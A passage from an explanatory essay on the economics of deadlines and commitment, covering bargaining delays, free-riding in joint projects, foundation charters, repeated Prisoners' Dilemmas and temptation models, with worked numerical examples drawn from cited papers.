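where β is the private benefit, κ the cost of delay per month, γ₀ the starting confidence that the rival's standard is poor, and γ\* the level below which a firm would concede at a deadline. Here that gives 10 × (0.25 + ln 1.25), or about 4.7 months. Concessions go on for the first 2.2 months, by which time confidence has fallen to 50%, and then nothing happens for 2.5 months.

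We can use the paper's equations to calculate what each firm expects on average, before it knows whether its standard is good.

| Deadline | What firms with poor standards do | Expected payoff per firm (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | hold out | 3.071 |
| 1 month | hold out | 2.971 |
| 2 months | concede gradually, then hold out | 3.068 |
| 3 months | concede gradually, then sometimes at the end | 3.163 |
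| 4.7 months | concede gradually, then always at the end | 3.328 |
| 6 months | the same, with a longer first phase | 3.322 |
| None | concede gradually until somebody has given in | 3.317 |

The best deadline leaves each firm only about £11,000 better off than having no deadline, while a one-month deadline leaves each £346,000 worse off. In this example, then, most of the benefit comes from letting the firms negotiate at all, and someone who isn't sure how long they need should choose a later deadline.

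Damiano and colleagues show that, in general, the best deadline is positive and finite when the initial conflict is intermediate, which in the example means a starting confidence between 50% and about 75%. If confidence is lower, firms with poor standards concede immediately, so there is no reason to wait. If it is higher, the firms learn so slowly that they do better to toss the coin at once. Within the intermediate range, the deadline should be later if there is more conflict, if delay does less harm, if the private benefit is larger, or if good and poor standards differ less in quality.

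This deadline is best for a firm that doesn't yet know how good its standard is. A firm that knows its standard is poor expects £2.8 million with no deadline or with any deadline of a month or more. It expects £2.9 million from an immediate coin toss, so it would prefer to decide at once. A firm with a good standard expects £4.65 million with the best deadline, £4.61 million with none and only £3.5 million from an immediate toss. The firms should therefore agree on a deadline before either knows whether its standard is good or poor. After that, a firm that pressed for an immediate decision might reveal that its standard was poor.

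The firms couldn't get the same result by informally agreeing to act as if there were a deadline. Damiano and colleagues show that without a deadline there is only one equilibrium in which firms with good standards always hold out, the one in the last row of the table. The firms have to be bound to keep talking until the deadline and to stop when it arrives. Either commitment can fail in practice, a problem that Damiano and colleagues deliberately set aside.

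A random end to the talks is no substitute for a fixed deadline. If talks can break down at a constant rate, with a coin toss then settling the outcome, the best rate is either zero, which means no deadline, or infinite, which means settling at once. A higher rate makes it more likely that the coin toss comes before a firm with a poor standard has conceded, and there is no known last moment at which that firm would concede.

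The paper suggests a real example, the period of separation that courts require before a divorce, during which a couple can settle their disputes. In Virginia the period was one year if the couple were contesting custody, visits or support for a child, and six months if they weren't. This fits the prediction that more conflict calls for a later deadline, but the evidence is only suggestive, because a legislator might also choose a longer period to protect children or discourage divorce.

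### Agreements at the last minute

The stalling in this model resembles what people do. In laboratory experiments published in 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found that agreements bunched just before the deadline. This bunching varied much less across experimental set-ups than other features of the outcome did. A 1983 study by Williams found a similar pattern in one sample of lawsuits, where 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself.

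Ann and Ben would have agreed in the first round, so the simple alternating-offers game doesn't explain these delays. Bargainers may be testing each other's resolve, as the two firms do, or they may be too optimistic. Yildiz (2004), in *Optimism, Deadline Effect and Stochastic Deadlines*, shows that agreement may wait for a firm deadline if both sides overestimate their bargaining power. Suppose Ann and Ben each think they have an 80% chance of making a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. With that offer four rounds away, each values waiting at 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.525. Together they want more than the whole pie, so they wait. With the offer five rounds away, waiting is worth only 0.472 to each, so they can agree at once. In Yildiz's model, the bunching disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers very frequently.

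We can't tell from bunching whether the deadline helped anyone. People who settle on the last day might have settled earlier without a deadline to wait for, or they might never have settled.

Evidence on whether time pressure leads to more agreements is mixed. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pools earlier studies, found that people under high time pressure conceded and cooperated more and were more likely to agree. The effects were weaker against an inflexible opponent. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports a later experiment in which tighter deadlines made pairs fail to agree more often. First proposals and concessions were much the same whatever the time limit, but pairs under pressure were less likely to settle on an equal split.

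Last-minute deals also made up a larger share of the agreements in that experiment when time was short. But this difference disappeared once the analysis included the pairs who never agreed, so part of the apparent rush to settle comes from leaving those pairs out.

A short deadline may work when the two sides are already close and lead to deadlock when they aren't, which would reconcile these findings. In the later experiment, time pressure increased disagreement most among pairs whose first proposals were furthest from compatible. The pooled studies also found less benefit from time pressure against a tough opponent. Both results fit this explanation, though neither tested it directly.

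### Should a negotiator reveal her deadline?

*Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines* (Moore, 2004) argues that negotiators who have a deadline of their own do better to reveal it than to hide it. Many try to hide it because they expect the other side to exploit it.

A final deadline usually ends the negotiation for both sides. If Ann has to leave on Friday, Ben can't make a deal with her on Saturday either. If her deadline is common knowledge, he has as much reason as she does to settle in time, so it doesn't work only against her. If he doesn't know about it, he carries on as though he had weeks, while she makes concessions to finish by Friday. Damiano and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model by Sandholm and Vulkan in which each player has a private deadline. In the only equilibrium, both players demand the whole pie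 until the earlier deadline arrives, and the player facing it then gives up everything.

Gino and Moore (2008) tested the advice again in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, varying the time pressure on negotiators, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's alternatives were if the talks failed. According to *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, negotiators did better when they revealed their deadlines, whether their alternatives were strong or weak.

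This second test needs some caution. In 2023, other researchers alleged that somebody had falsified data in four of Francesca Gino's other papers. Gino denies falsifying data. Her co-authors have since recorded who handled the data in their joint work, and Moore stated in a June 2024 note that Gino ran this study and collected and analysed its data. He makes no allegation about it, and the original materials and data are public. Still, the study adds less to the 2004 result than an independent replication would. Popular advice such as Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, which makes the same recommendation to house sellers, shouldn't count as further evidence unless it has data of its own.

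The theory also suggests that the advice would fail if the other side loses nothing when the talks end. A buyer who wants one particular house has a reason to hurry, because he loses it if the seller's deadline passes. But if he would be equally happy with the house next door, he loses nothing, and telling him the deadline only invites a lower offer.

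## Joint projects and repeated dealings

Unlike negotiators, who want different outcomes, partners in a joint project can want exactly the same outcome and still put off the work, because each would like the others to do it. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) analyse such partnerships in *Delay and Deadlines*. One of their examples is two entrepreneurs who are both trying to raise money.

Suppose Nina and Omar have founded a company that is worth nothing until one of them finds an investor. It will then be worth £100,000 to each founder, whoever finds the investor. Searching full time costs the searcher £7,000 a week in effort, and one person searching full time takes ten weeks on average. Each week without an investor also costs each founder £1,000. If Nina were on her own, she would search full time, at an average cost of £80,000, and end up £20,000 ahead on average.

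Together they could search full time and halve the wait. But suppose Omar searches for only a seventh of his time, and Nina is considering putting off a week's search. There is about a 1.4% chance that he will find an investor in the meantime and save her the £7,000, which is worth £100 to her. Her own week of searching has roughly a one-in-ten chance of bringing the launch forward by a week, so putting it off also costs her £100, and she doesn't mind whether she searches or waits. If Omar searched more, she would leave it to him, and if he searched less, she would search more. In the symmetric equilibrium, both search for a seventh of their time. They take 35 weeks on average to find an investor, much longer than one founder would take alone, and each ends up £30,000 ahead.

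Neither founder could do better by changing only their own policy. Being able to commit wouldn't help them much either. If Nina bound herself to search full time, Omar would stop searching, and she would expect £20,000 while he expected £90,000. She would do better to bind herself never to search, which would leave all the work to him. But Omar has the same incentive, so they are in a game of chicken.

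If the founders get nothing unless they find an investor by a deadline, relying on each other becomes riskier as it approaches, and they both search full time for the last three and a half weeks. But the deadline doesn't make them better off. With a two-week deadline, each expects about £20,000. With any deadline of three and a half weeks or more, each expects £30,000, the same as with none, because the extra work only makes up for the risk of ending with nothing. Campbell and colleagues show that when partners can see each other's successes, as the founders can, a deadline can stop free-riding but can't raise what the partners expect to gain.

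### Projects that may be impossible

The result changes if nobody knows whether the project can succeed. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies teams whose members can't observe one another's effort and are unsure how long the project will take or how it will end. Free-riding makes members work less and put work off. They do less as time passes without a success, though they never stop completely. The larger the team, the longer the project takes, if it succeeds at all. Bonatti and Hörner show that deadlines help, but better monitoring of effort may not.

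Suppose there is a 50% chance that no investor would ever back the company, and that otherwise each week of one person's full-time search has a 10% chance of success. After ten such weeks without success, the chance that any investor would back the company has fallen to 26%. Two founders searching full time reach that point in five weeks. If each searches for a seventh of the time, they need 35 weeks, and every week of delay leaves them worse off. As Campbell and colleagues explain, a deadline is valuable in Bonatti and Hörner's setting because it makes the team work harder and so learn sooner whether the project is feasible.

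Past effort can encourage a team as well as discourage it. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, considers projects that need an unknown total amount of work. Each failed attempt to start an old car makes it more likely that the engine is dead, but if you are looking for keys that must be in one of ten rooms, each empty room makes the next one more promising. In projects like the key search, a member who works now encourages the others to work later. This offsets some of the free-riding, though the team still does too little in equilibrium.

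Külpmann also finds that effort always rises just before the deadline, even under the plan that is best for the whole team. This happens because, in his model, each increase in pace is harder on members than the last, so they want to spread the remaining work over the time left. A last-minute rush is therefore not good evidence of either free-riding or present bias.

Artificial agents can have similar reasons to wait. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith define "labour games", in which a group has to perform an action its members would rather avoid a set number of times before time runs out. Each agent tries to contribute as little as it can without putting completion too much at risk. The paper shows that a rational agent tends to delay acting until its actions become critical to finishing the task. For example, an agent that can act once per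 step might leave three necessary actions until the last three steps. Once an agent is committed to finishing, less capable agents have no reason to contribute. An earlier deadline would make agents that delay start sooner, but it wouldn't make them better off if waiting does them no harm.

### Partners who hide their success

Suppose again that an investor certainly exists, but that Nina and Omar can now each find one without the other knowing, and that a second investor would be worth a further £60,000 to each of them. If Omar knew that Nina had succeeded, he would stop searching, because a week's search would bring him about £6,000 on average and cost him £7,000. But his search would also bring Nina about £6,000 on average, without any work on her part. So if the deadline is close enough, she says nothing, stops searching and lets him carry on.

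Campbell and colleagues work out how the partners behave for any deadline. The next table applies their equations to the two founders.

| Deadline | What the founders do | Average wait | Expected payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | search full time, hide any success | 5 weeks | £40,000 |
| 13.9 weeks | the same | 13.9 weeks | £61,000 |
| 30 weeks | search less intensively, hide any success | 30 weeks | £45,000 |
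| 45 weeks | the same | 45 weeks | £30,000 |
| 80 weeks | launch at the first success for 35 weeks, then hide any success | 38.7 weeks | £30,000 |
| None | launch at the first success | 35 weeks | £30,000 |

The best deadline is the longest one that keeps both founders searching full time until they succeed. If the deadline is longer, each stops searching full time because they become too confident that the other has already found somebody. Between 14 and 45 weeks, they do the same total amount of searching, so the extra time is wasted. With more than 45 weeks, a successful founder who stayed silent until the end would lose too much from the delay, so at first they launch as soon as either succeeds.

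A tighter deadline can therefore lengthen the wait. *Time to Decide* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2011), an earlier version of the work about committees gathering information, pointed this out. Moving the founders' deadline from 80 weeks to 45 raises the average wait from 38.7 weeks to 45, because it removes the period in which they would have announced a success. The company also starts with more money on average, but the longer wait and extra searching offset this gain, so the founders' expected payoff doesn't change. Moving the deadline from 45 weeks to 14 shortens the wait and doubles the payoff.

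This reversal happens only if the original deadline is long and the second success is valuable. If the second investor were worth £50,000 instead of £60,000, the founders would hide a success only in the last 30 weeks. Thirty weeks is less than the 35 weeks they take on average when they launch at the first success, so a tighter deadline would always shorten the wait.

Hiding a success causes delay, but if the founders had to report one at once, neither could expect more than £30,000 under any deadline. When they may keep quiet, each can expect £61,000 under the best deadline. The chance to rest while the other works is an extra reward for finding an investor first, so both search harder. A binding agreement to search full time until they had two investors would raise this to £80,000 each, but neither could check whether the other was keeping it.

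Larger teams need shorter deadlines to keep everyone working. If a third founder joined, and a third investor were worth £40,000 to each founder, all three would search full time only if the deadline were about 5.4 weeks or less. With three people searching, each suspects sooner that somebody else has succeeded.

Some evidence supports strict deadlines for teams. Campbell and colleagues cite studies of microcomputer firms from the late 1980s, in which executive teams that decided quickly still used plenty of information and considered many alternatives. Their firms also did better. But good teams may be able to decide faster, so this doesn't show that deadlines caused the success.

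### Waiting for news

A group may also delay because some of its members are waiting for news. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) gives the example of a railway through two regions. Both regions have to approve it and share the cost, but only the region where a certain firm later builds a factory will benefit.

Suppose the railway costs every resident of both regions £40 and is worth £100 to every resident of the region that gets the factory. At first the two regions are equally likely to get the factory. If the firm has chosen A, the news may come out at any time, while a choice of B would stay secret until after the vote. Each day without news therefore makes B more likely. Nobody discounts the future.

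If the regions have to vote at once, both approve, because every resident expects to gain £10. Without a deadline, A still votes in favour at once, but B prefers to wait. B can't wait for ever, because A will vote against the railway once A's chance of getting the factory is below 40%. So B waits until that chance has fallen to exactly 40% and then approves. There is a one-in-six chance that news of a factory in A comes first, in which case B blocks the railway for good. On average, without the deadline, residents of B gain £16.67 and residents of A gain nothing. If the regions have equal populations, the average gain across both falls from £10 to £8.33.

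B's policy is best for B, and a deadline makes B worse off. The deadline raises average welfare only because A gains more than B loses. If A made up only a fifth of the population, the average without a deadline would be £13.33, and letting B wait would be better. In general, Ginzburg finds that when the two sides would otherwise delay, a deadline maximizes average welfare unless the side in A's position is small and the project is expensive. Many parliaments require a minimum wait between readings of a bill, but in his model such a rule is never better than having none, because B already waits as long as waiting benefits it.

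A higher cost can have the same effect as an earlier deadline. If the railway cost £45 per resident, A would withdraw its support sooner, so B would have to settle sooner. The chance of approval would rise from 83% to 91%, although the railway would be worse for everybody.

### Closing dates for other people

The founders and the regions face their own deadlines, but when someone sets up a charitable foundation with a closing date, the date usually binds other people. Without one, later boards may keep the foundation open to preserve their jobs, influence or prestige after it has stopped doing any good. A fixed date gains nothing when one person with constant aims both invests and decides when to close. Because later boards have their own aims, a fixed date can be worth having, and Jaag works out when it is.

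Suppose a foundation's operations are worth £3 million in its first year, £2 million in its second and £1 million in its third. They are worth minus £1 million in the fourth year, minus £2 million in the fifth and minus £3 million every year after that. The founder discounts each further year by 10%. Left to themselves, later boards would never close the foundation.

The founder also has to consider an early manager who builds up the organisation. No contract can specify how hard the manager works. The benefits of the work fade by 20% a year, and the manager personally receives half of them. If the foundation will last for T years, the value of a unit of effort is proportional to

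B(T) = 1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + … + 0.72ᵀ⁻¹,

where 0.72 combines the fading with the discounting. The manager's effort is also proportional to B(T), because the manager works harder when the effort will pay for longer. The total value of the effort, after subtracting its cost, is therefore proportional to B(T) squared. Let it be £0.5 million times B(T)².

| Foundation closes after | Value of operations alone (£ million) | Value including the manager's effort (£ million) |
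|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Year 2 | 4.80 | 6.28 |
| Year 3 | 5.61 | 8.12 |
| Year 4 | 4.88 | 8.29 |
| Year 5 | 3.57 | 7.72 |
| Never | −14.15 | −7.77 |

The founder can find the best date by adding years as long as the value of the next year's operations, plus the value of the extra effort that a longer life would induce, is above zero. The fourth year loses £0.73 million in operations but induces extra effort worth £0.91 million, so it is worth adding, while the fifth is not. Jaag's Proposition 2 gives three conditions for a finite date to be best: the first year is worthwhile, the yearly values stay within fixed limits, and they eventually become and remain negative. If the gain from adding a year changes from positive to negative only once, there is a single best date, and it beats both a perpetual charter and boards that would never close.

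In this example, the charter has to guarantee that the foundation will stay open until the closing date, as well as require it to close then. In the fourth year, the manager's earlier work still adds about £0.9 million, but this is less than that year's loss of £1 million, so even a board that shared the founder's aims would close a year early if it could. The manager would foresee this and work less, and the foundation would be worth £8.12 million instead of £8.29 million.

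People seeking funding may offer a deadline themselves. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, models a startup that knows how its project is going and an investor who doesn't. Suppose the project needs £1 million a year for two years. There is a 50% chance of a working prototype after one year and, if there is one, a 50% chance of a finished product after the second. Without a prototype after one year, the startup can't finish in time. If the product would be worth £7 million to the investor, paying for both years costs £2 million for an expected return of £1.75 million, so the investor refuses. If the startup commits to report after a year whether it has a prototype, the investor can stop paying if there isn't one. The expected cost falls to £1.5 million, and the investor agrees.

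The startup would rather not offer this date, because it wants the funding to last as long as possible. If the product were worth £9 million, the investor would pay for both years without an interim report, and the startup wouldn't promise one. Senkov finds more generally that a startup sets an interim deadline only when its project isn't promising enough to attract funding otherwise.

### Promising never to stop

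Sometimes a foundation's founder should promise permanence instead of setting a deadline. In Jaag's Proposition 1, the later board shares the founder's aims but can't see how hard the early manager worked. The manager benefits from the work only if the foundation stays open.

Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. Without the manager's contribution, operating is worth £3 million in good conditions and minus £2.2 million in bad ones. A board that is free to close will do so in bad conditions. The manager knows this, and does work that adds £1 million to the value of operating and costs £50,000 in effort. The foundation is then worth half of £4 million, less the £50,000, or £1.95 million.

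Under a perpetual charter, the manager's work is certain to be used, so the manager does twice as much. This work adds £2 million and costs £200,000. Operating is now worth £5 million in good conditions and loses only £200,000 in bad ones. The foundation is worth £2.2 million, so the founder gains £250,000 by promising permanence.

The charter has to be binding, because in bad conditions the board would still prefer to close and save the £200,000. The gain also depends on the manager's work being hidden. If the board could see it, the manager would do slightly more, adding £2.2 million, just enough to persuade the board to stay open in bad conditions. The foundation would then be worth £2.36 million without any promise. Jaag shows that a perpetual charter can still be better when the board sees the manager's work, but his conditions require bad times to be unlikely and the manager to receive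 only a small share of the benefit.

### A known last round

Two people who deal with each other repeatedly can also be worse off when their dealings have a fixed end. In one version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0, so defecting is always better in a single round.

Now let them play for ever, with a discount factor of δ per round. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout is worth

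3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Defecting now earns 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). This equals the value of cooperating when δ is 0.5, so the threat can sustain cooperation whenever δ is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 to each player, while a player who defects now gets 14. If both had defected from the start, each would get 10.

In a known last round, the players can no longer threaten to withhold future cooperation, so both defect. In the round before, both know that they will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate in this round either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so rational players defect from the beginning.

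This happens however late the last round is. With a known end after 100 rounds, each player gets just under 10 instead of 30, although the rounds after the hundredth would have added less than 0.001 in total. Most of the loss comes from the rounds before the deadline, when the players could still have cooperated. A pair who would have defected in every round anyway lose almost nothing.

Cooperation can survive if the end comes at random. Suppose the players don't discount, but their dealings have a 10% chance of ending after each round. The 90% chance of another round has the same effect as a δ of 0.9, so they can cooperate and expect 30 points each over an average of ten rounds. If they know there will be exactly ten rounds, backward induction leaves them with 10 points each.

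They could also cooperate until a known end if a contract imposed a fine of more than 2 points for defecting, since 2 is the most that defecting can gain in one round. Sometimes they don't need a contract, because they have something else to lose. Suppose that after the last round they can start a joint project worth 4 to each if both take part, while anyone who takes part alone loses 1. Each can refuse to take part if the other has defected. If δ is 0.9, cooperating in the last round and then starting the project is worth 6.6, while defecting and losing the project is worth 5.

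### How far people unravel

People usually cooperate for much longer than backward induction predicts. In experiments published in 1986, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new partner for each game. Experienced players typically cooperated at first and defected near the end, and they began to defect earlier as they gained more experience. With the payoffs used here and no discounting, a pair that cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for three would get 24 points each, much closer to the 30 from cooperating throughout than to the 10 from defecting throughout.

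David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that rational players may also cooperate if they aren't sure what kind of partner they have. In a simple version, your partner either always defects or cooperates until you defect. There are ten rounds, and you value points equally in every round. You could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, switching to defection earlier if your partner defects. Compared with defecting throughout, this gains you 18 points against the cooperative partner and loses you 1 against the other, so it is worthwhile if the chance that your partner is cooperative is more than one in 19. With only two rounds left, the chance must be more than one in three, so cooperation becomes harder to justify as the end approaches.

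In a 2005 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of the same average length that had a fixed last round. People cooperated more in the games that ended at random. This fits the theory, though players who knew which round was last still cooperated some of the time.

Later work has found that unravelling is common but slow. In 2018 Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel combined earlier experiments with a new one. They found that people learn to cooperate until a particular round, as long as their partner does too. Among pairs who cooperate, the first defection comes earlier as people gain experience. How much people cooperate at the start depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds, although backward induction implies that neither should matter.

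Most experiments are too short to show whether this process would eventually eliminate cooperation, so Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. For several days the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, but this trend levelled off after about a week. Around 40% of the players went on cooperating as long as their partners did, even though it cost them money. With so many such players, even someone who cares only about their own points has good reason to cooperate for most of the game.

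## Commitment compared with an outside deadline

A contract that fined defectors would have kept these players cooperating to the end. Many of the people whom a deadline helped in earlier sections could have done just as well by binding themselves. Eve could have committed to ten pieces of apple, the seller of machines could have destroyed her tools, and the employee could have committed the day before to writing her report on the first Saturday.

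### A deadline is one commitment among many

Suppose an agent can commit to any policy or to any limit on her later choices, everyone believes her commitment, and making it does not itself leave her worse off. She can then commit to stopping by T, which puts her and everyone else in exactly the position that an outside deadline at T would. Her best commitment therefore leaves her at least as well off as the deadline would.

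Write A for what she achieves unaided, D for what she achieves under the deadline, and C for the least upper bound of what she could achieve by committing, all judged at the start. Then D ≤ C, and therefore

D − A ≤ C − A.

The left side is the benefit of the deadline and the right side is the benefit of being able to commit, so a deadline can never help more than commitment would. An agent who meets all five conditions of the subset proof already achieves C without committing, so the right side is zero and a deadline can't help her. The sophisticated employee's report costs her 5 unaided and would cost 3 under her best commitment, so a deadline can save her at most 2, and a deadline on the third Saturday saves her the full 2.

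A commitment can often do more than any deadline. Fred needed to bind himself to keep saying "1", and the employee with a free film ticket needed a rule against using it early. Meacham points out that an agent might also bind herself only for a particular situation and leave her other choices open.

The argument has limits. The tenant with the unbreakable lease can't commit to leaving after one year, because she has no power to leave. A deadline may also bind several people at once, and neither Nina nor Omar could have created their best deadline by binding only one founder. But they could have agreed on it together. If they could have enforced any joint agreement, no outside deadline would have improved on their best agreement.

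### What an outsider can supply

Few people can commit to anything they like without help or sacrifice. Odysseus could decide to sail past the Sirens tied to the mast, but he needed a crew to tie him there and to ignore him when he begged for release. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the paper by Robert Strotz that introduced the subject to economics, opens with that passage from the *Odyssey*. Strotz's milder example was his own salary, which he took in twelve monthly payments instead of nine. His employer enforced the arrangement, and he gave up the interest he could have earned by taking the money sooner.

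Strotz adds that we should expect people to regret their commitments later, at least for a moment, because otherwise the commitments would have been pointless. So an enforcer who gives way when the agent objects is of little use. Hyndman and Bisin describe a study in which smokers who wanted to quit could deposit money in a bank account and would lose it if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Those in the commitment group were more likely to pass a surprise test a year after they started. The smokers chose the commitment themselves, but they needed someone else to hold the money and run the test.

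An outside deadline can also make a commitment credible. The seller of machines may intend never to cut her price, but her customers can't see her intentions. If the law closes her shop on Friday, they know she can't sell for less after that, so they don't have to trust her.

An outsider may also foresee what the agent does not. The naive owner of the leaking roof always expected to mend it the next day, so he would have gained nothing from the power to commit. A deadline can therefore leave such a person better off than the power to commit would, but not better off than the best commitment he could have made.

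It is harder to say who should choose the date. Strotz thought that the usual advice to respect a person's wishes doesn't settle this, because those wishes change over time. He tentatively suggested that people are as good as the state at dividing their resources between future dates, provided none of them is close. He would therefore let a man bind himself to a plan that began a couple of years later. In the beta-delta model, β then reduces the weight of every year in the plan equally, so his present bias doesn't distort it. But being allowed to commit doesn't help someone who sees no need for a plan.

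### Committing, or planning around a later self

Strotz distinguished two strategies for a person who knows that he will later want to abandon his plan. In precommitment, he removes the later options or attaches a penalty to them. In consistent planning, he rejects every plan that he wouldn't follow and chooses the best of the rest.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated employee plans consistently in this sense. Doing so lets her avoid the naive agent's cost of 13, but her cost is still 2 higher than it would have been with a commitment.

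Some ways of discounting the future do not create this conflict. In Strotz's example, a man gives special weight to a glass of champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that weight stays the same as the date approaches. If he gives it special weight because the date is still some months away, the weight may change as the date gets closer, and his plans may change with it.

A person who discounts utility by its distance in time will keep to his plans only if each further year reduces the weight by the same factor. Let λ(s) be the weight he gives to utility s years away. In 1956, he weighs 1957 against 1958 in the ratio λ(1) to λ(2). In 1957, he weighs the same two years in the ratio λ(0) to λ(1). These ratios must be equal, as must the ratios for every other pair of neighbouring years, so λ(s) = kˢ for some constant k. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the weights are instead 1, 0.5,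 0.5 and so on. In 1956 he gives 1957 and 1958 equal weight, but in 1957 he gives 1957 twice the weight of 1958.

People use commitment less than we might expect if it is so useful. Strotz argues that this is because they don't know what they will want later or what opportunities they will have, and are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

### The cost of rigidity

Suppose the agent has to do a task either now, at a cost of 3, or later, at a cost of either 1 or 7 with equal probability. Her β is 0.5 and her δ is 1.

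If she doesn't know the later cost when she decides, she expects it to be 4. That feels like 2 to her, which is less than the cost of 3 for doing the task now, so she waits and bears a cost of 4 on average. A deadline that makes her do the task now saves her 1 on average.

Now suppose she learns the later cost before she decides. If it is 1, it feels like 0.5, and she rightly waits. If it is 7, it feels like 3.5, and she rightly does the task at once for 3. Her bias is as strong as before, but it no longer changes what she does. Her average cost is 2, and the same deadline would raise it by 1.

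She might also learn the later cost only some of the time. The next table gives her average cost, judged from the day before, and includes the case in which she learns the later cost half of the time.

| What she knows when she decides | Unaided | Must do it now | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the later cost | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| The later cost, half of the time | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The later cost, always | 2 | 3 | 2 |

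In the middle row, the deadline prevents her good decisions as much as it corrects her mistakes. Her best commitment is to do the task now unless she has learnt that it will cost only 1 later, an exception that a fixed deadline can't make.

Information helps her only if her bias isn't too strong. With β below 3/7, a later cost of 7 feels like less than 3, so she waits even when she knows it is coming. Her average cost is then 4 whatever she knows, and the deadline again reduces it by 1. By contrast, Heidhues and Strack's theorem about independent daily draws describes problems in which the value of flexibility always outweighs the harm from bias, however strong the bias is.

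A commitment has only drawbacks for an agent with no bias. Campbell, Capponi and Parashar (2026), in *Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals*, study a household saving for a goal with a fixed date, such as college, that may also face an emergency. They compare a household that can decide at that date whether to pay for college with one that has agreed in advance to pay if it can afford to. In their calibrations, the commitment does the most harm at intermediate levels of wealth.

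Their simplest model shows why. College costs £100,000 now, and an emergency that is certain to come next period costs another £100,000. The household gives a weight of 0.1 to paying for college and 0.9 to covering the emergency. If it has at least half of the money for the emergency but not all of it, investing gives it an even chance of reaching the full amount.

- With £100,000, paying for college leaves nothing, for a score of 0.1. Keeping the money scores 0.9, so the commitment costs the household 0.8.
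- With £150,000, paying for college leaves £50,000 and scores 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The commitment costs 0.35.
- With £200,000, it can pay for both, and the commitment costs nothing.

Below £100,000 the commitment also costs nothing, since the household can't pay for college anyway.

### When more choice is better, and when it is worse

Economists describe the value of keeping options open by asking how people rank menus, which are sets of options they will choose from later. In David Kreps's early theory of this kind, from 1979, adding an option to a menu never makes it worse. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, recount his result that such rankings always fit a person who maximizes expected utility but doesn't yet know her later tastes.

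Suppose a diner books a restaurant in the morning. By lunchtime she will want either fish or soup, with equal probability. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. A third dish can't hurt her, because she can ignore it. The subset proof applies the same reasoning to policies.

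Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop the assumption that an unwanted dish is harmless. Their diner prefers a vegetarian meal to a hamburger when she thinks about it in the morning, but knows that at lunchtime she will crave the hamburger. Each dish x has a value u(x), which is what it would be worth if it were the only dish available, and a temptation v(x). A menu is worth

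(the highest u + v on the menu) − (the highest v on the menu).

She chooses the dish with the highest u + v. Her cost of self-control is the highest temptation on the menu minus the temptation of the dish she chooses.

Let the vegetarian meal have a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger a u of 4 and a v of 3. The vegetarian meal alone is worth 10. With both dishes on the menu, she orders the vegetarian meal, since 10 + 0 is more than 4 + 3, but the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Removing the hamburger, which she wouldn't have ordered, therefore makes her better off by 3. If the hamburger's v were 8, she would order it, and the menu would be worth 12 − 8 = 4.

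Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences in the morning and at lunchtime. This is the main difference from Strotz's theory, in which removing an option can never be a clear improvement, because one self gains and another may lose. The diner is clearly better off without the hamburger. The subset proof doesn't cover her case because it requires the vegetarian meal to be worth the same whether or not there is a hamburger on the menu.

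The theory doesn't imply that the agent will want deadlines for her work. In an appendix, Hyndman and Bisin apply it to a task that she may do on any day before a deadline, after which the task lapses. They prove that she always does at least as well with more time. Suppose the task brings her 10, the effort of doing it is either 4 or 8 each day, with equal probability, and resisting the temptation to wait adds half as much again. With one day, she does the task if the effort is 4, for a net gain of 4, and otherwise lets it lapse. Having the task available is therefore worth 2 to her on average, compared with 3 if she has two days.

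The deadline doesn't remove the temptation, because she can still leave the task undone on the last day. If somebody made her do it on the first day, she would have nothing to resist and would gain 4 (10 less the average cost of 6), which is more than she gets with either deadline. The theory can therefore justify requiring her to act by a certain date, but not setting a date after which she merely loses the chance.

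Gul and Pesendorfer assume that only the most tempting item on a menu matters. This implies that if a person likes one menu at least as much as another, the combined menu must rank between the two, a property called "set betweenness". Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that this property rules out plausible kinds of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention one, temptation that accumulates as the menu grows. Someone working beside a television and a telephone may find the two together harder to resist than either alone, and would then gain more from removing both than Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

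### How much freedom to leave

Amador and colleagues ask which options a person should leave open when she expects both to learn something useful and to be tempted.

Suppose she has £1,800 to divide between this year and next, spending c this year and saving k. This year she will learn how urgent her needs are, θ, but nobody else will be able to check. Beforehand, she wants to maximize the average of θ ln c + ln k. When it is time to spend, she will maximize θ ln c + β ln k. Let θ be equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5, and let β be 0.8.

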